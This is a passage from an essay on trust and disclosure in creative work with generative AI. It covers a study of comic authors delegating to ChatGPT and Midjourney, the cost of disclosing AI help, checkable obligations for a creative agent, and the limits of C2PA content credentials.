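For Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, 16 authors of digital comics drafted a story about school, designed its main character and drew that character. They used ChatGPT 3.5 for the first two steps and the image generator Midjourney for the third, with 10 to 15 minutes for each and more on request. The researchers kept the prompts and outputs, and interviewed the authors after each step. They sorted each author's approach into five levels:

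| Level | What the author does |
|---|---|
| Full | Accepts everything the AI produces |
| High | Makes slight changes to the AI's work |
| Middle | Reworks the AI's suggestions to fit the author's own idea |
| Low | Uses the AI only to evaluate the author's idea |
| None | Works without AI |

At each step, every author delegated something, and at least half chose one of the two highest levels of delegation. In the two text-based steps, authors who delegated more wrote longer prompts on average but mostly finished sooner.

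The researchers then asked the 16 authors how much of each of the three steps they would delegate in future. In 28 of the 48 answers, the author wanted to delegate a different amount than they just had, and in 23 of those they wanted to delegate less. The most common complaint, raised 13 times, was the effort of rewriting prompts to get the intended result. Unoriginal output and a loss of agency came up ten times each, and one author asked, "Do I even need to do anything?"

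The starting levels probably overstate how much these authors would normally delegate, because the researchers told them to use AI. The future levels are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether the authors kept to them. Newer models may produce less generic stories and need fewer corrections than ChatGPT 3.5. Authors could still complain about agency, since a better draft leaves them with even less to do.

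Based on these complaints, Kim and colleagues propose defining trust in a creative AI as its ability to offer original ideas and produce work that fits the author's intention, with minimal prompting. This definition is their interpretation of the interviews, and they didn't measure trust in this sense. In Lee and See's terms, it describes trustworthiness rather than trust. Kim and colleagues also suggest measuring the gap between how much originality an author expects and how much the author gets, which would test whether trust is calibrated.

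The two parts of the definition, originality and fit with the author's intention, also conflict. The safest way for an agent to match an intention is to offer what the author has already imagined, and the more it departs from that, the more likely a mismatch becomes. A single "trust" score would hide this conflict, so a designer should probably ask authors about originality and fit separately.

### What disclosure costs

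People are likely to judge the same work less favorably when its author says that AI helped. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. In another experiment, 565 people judged identical paintings to be less beautiful, novel and meaningful when the label credited an AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) adds that, without labels, people tend to attribute the works they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them.

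Authors therefore have a reason to keep quiet about the AI's help, and may not even think of the AI as an author. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* describes a study in which AI wrote entire postcard messages for participants. The participants felt little ownership of the messages but didn't name the AI as the author either.

For disclosure to work, the agent must give the author an accurate record of what it added, and the author must be honest with the audience about those additions. A contract with the agent can secure only the record, but the record gives the author the facts needed to be honest with the audience.

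### Obligations a creative partner can owe

Suppose the novelist asks an agent to improve the dialogue in chapter three. Nobody can write a test for good dialogue, but the agent can still owe the novelist four things that someone else can check:

| Obligation | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the agreed part | Compare the manuscript before and after | A permitted line of dialogue that gives away the ending |
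| Keep earlier versions | Restore an old draft and compare its hash with one saved at the time | Work that nobody saved |
| Disclose sources and AI contributions | Read the log of pages opened and text inserted | The influence of the model's training data |
| Leave final choices to the author | Look for the author's acceptance of each passage | Whether the author read the passage |

For the first obligation, let $A$ be the set of passages the agent may change and $D$ the set that differ after its work. A program only has to confirm that $D \subseteq A$. For the last, an acceptance should lapse if the agent changes the passage again, as a test result does in the shop's second rule. If $P$ is the set of passages containing the agent's text, the rule is

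$$\mathbf{G}\,\Big(\text{publish} \rightarrow \bigwedge_{p \in P} (\lnot\text{edit}_p\;\mathbf{S}\;\text{accept}_p)\Big),$$

where $\text{edit}_p$ is a change by the agent to passage $p$. This guarantees that the novelist had a chance to refuse each passage. It can't guarantee real consideration, and the comic authors who felt they were just following the AI had also been free to refuse.

Disclosure of sources is the weakest of the four. A log can show that the agent opened another writer's story before drafting a scene, but not which books in the model's training data shaped a sentence. Benford and colleagues make the same point about an image generator that draws a badger without indicating which training pictures influenced it. A search for matching text can find close copying, but it can't detect a borrowed plot.

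Recording what each partner did is also better than calculating each partner's share of the work. Gallotta and colleagues point out that a writer may supply 20% of the words and 80% of the creative vision, and that an objective measure of contribution may not make sense for some works. The novelist can avoid the problem by stating that the agent redrafted the dialogue in chapter three and that the plot was already in place. The saved versions can support both statements.

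### What a content credential records

An editor's log normally stays with the editor when someone shares the finished picture or recording. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called a *Content Credential*, to a file. The credential consists of statements about the file, a hash that ties them to the file's contents, and a digital signature.

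C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how to record AI's part in a work. The history of a book cover might look like this:

| What happened | Recorded action | Recorded source |
|---|---|---|
| An image generator made a forest | Created, with the time and the software | AI model |
| An illustrator opened the picture in an editor | Opened, with a reference to the original | None needed |
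| The illustrator painted a fox | Edited | Human edits |
| An AI tool removed a tree | Edited, with the coordinates of the area | Mixture including AI |

A credential can also mark AI-written paragraphs in a document or a replaced phrase in a song. It can include the prompts and reference images, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information.

If the credential is intact, a reader can learn which key signed it and whether anyone has altered the statements since. The statements can still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a credential can be cryptographically valid even if it states that a human made a picture and an AI model generated every pixel. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that a signer can also add a credential long after the work was made.

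The core C2PA standard also does not identify people, and leaves creators' names to optional extensions. The entry for the fox therefore shows that the software recorded a human edit, but not who painted the fox or whether that person copied an AI sketch from another window.

A missing credential doesn't show how a work was made, because credentials are optional and, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots and most uploads remove them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* describes a partial remedy, in which software looks up the lost credential using a watermark or a fingerprint of the image.

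Checking credentials also has problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that approved checking programs sometimes disagreed about the same file, and that some accepted signing certificates that their issuers had withdrawn. Some credentials became impossible to verify as certificates expired, a particular drawback for art that people may argue about decades later. The researchers advise against relying on the system yet for journalism or legal evidence. A credential is still a convenient way for the illustrator to disclose honestly how a work was made, but saved drafts would be better evidence in a dispute.

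### Taste and sincerity

Benford and colleagues borrow an account of trust in art from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. An audience may trust an artist's competence to make good work, sincerity in acting for artistic reasons, and steadfastness in pursuing a particular aesthetic. None of these requires the artist to serve the audience's interests, so a contract suits them poorly.

People can learn something about a system's competence and steadfastness by working with it repeatedly. Craig Vear, one of the paper's authors, builds robots that improvise with musicians. Each has a small range of movements, its own "theory of music" and a set of data that grows with every musician it plays with. Musicians come to trust that a robot will respond in its characteristic way, even though they can't predict the notes. A novelist could learn an agent's habits in the same way, though a new version of the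 model might change them suddenly.

Sincerity is harder to attribute to an agent. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that current agents lack intrinsic motivation and intentions of their own, and act only on outside inputs. If so, an agent has no artistic commitment to betray. An honest account of the AI's part still helps an audience judge whether the human who presents the work is sincere.

Taste is hard to write into a contract for a different reason. If the novelist bans a list of clichés from the dialogue, the agent can comply and still write a dull scene. The novelist could instead require a named editor's approval, which a program can check, but the editor still has to judge the scene. The contract can require the agent to provide several different versions of the scene and keep the original intact, so that someone with taste has a real choice.
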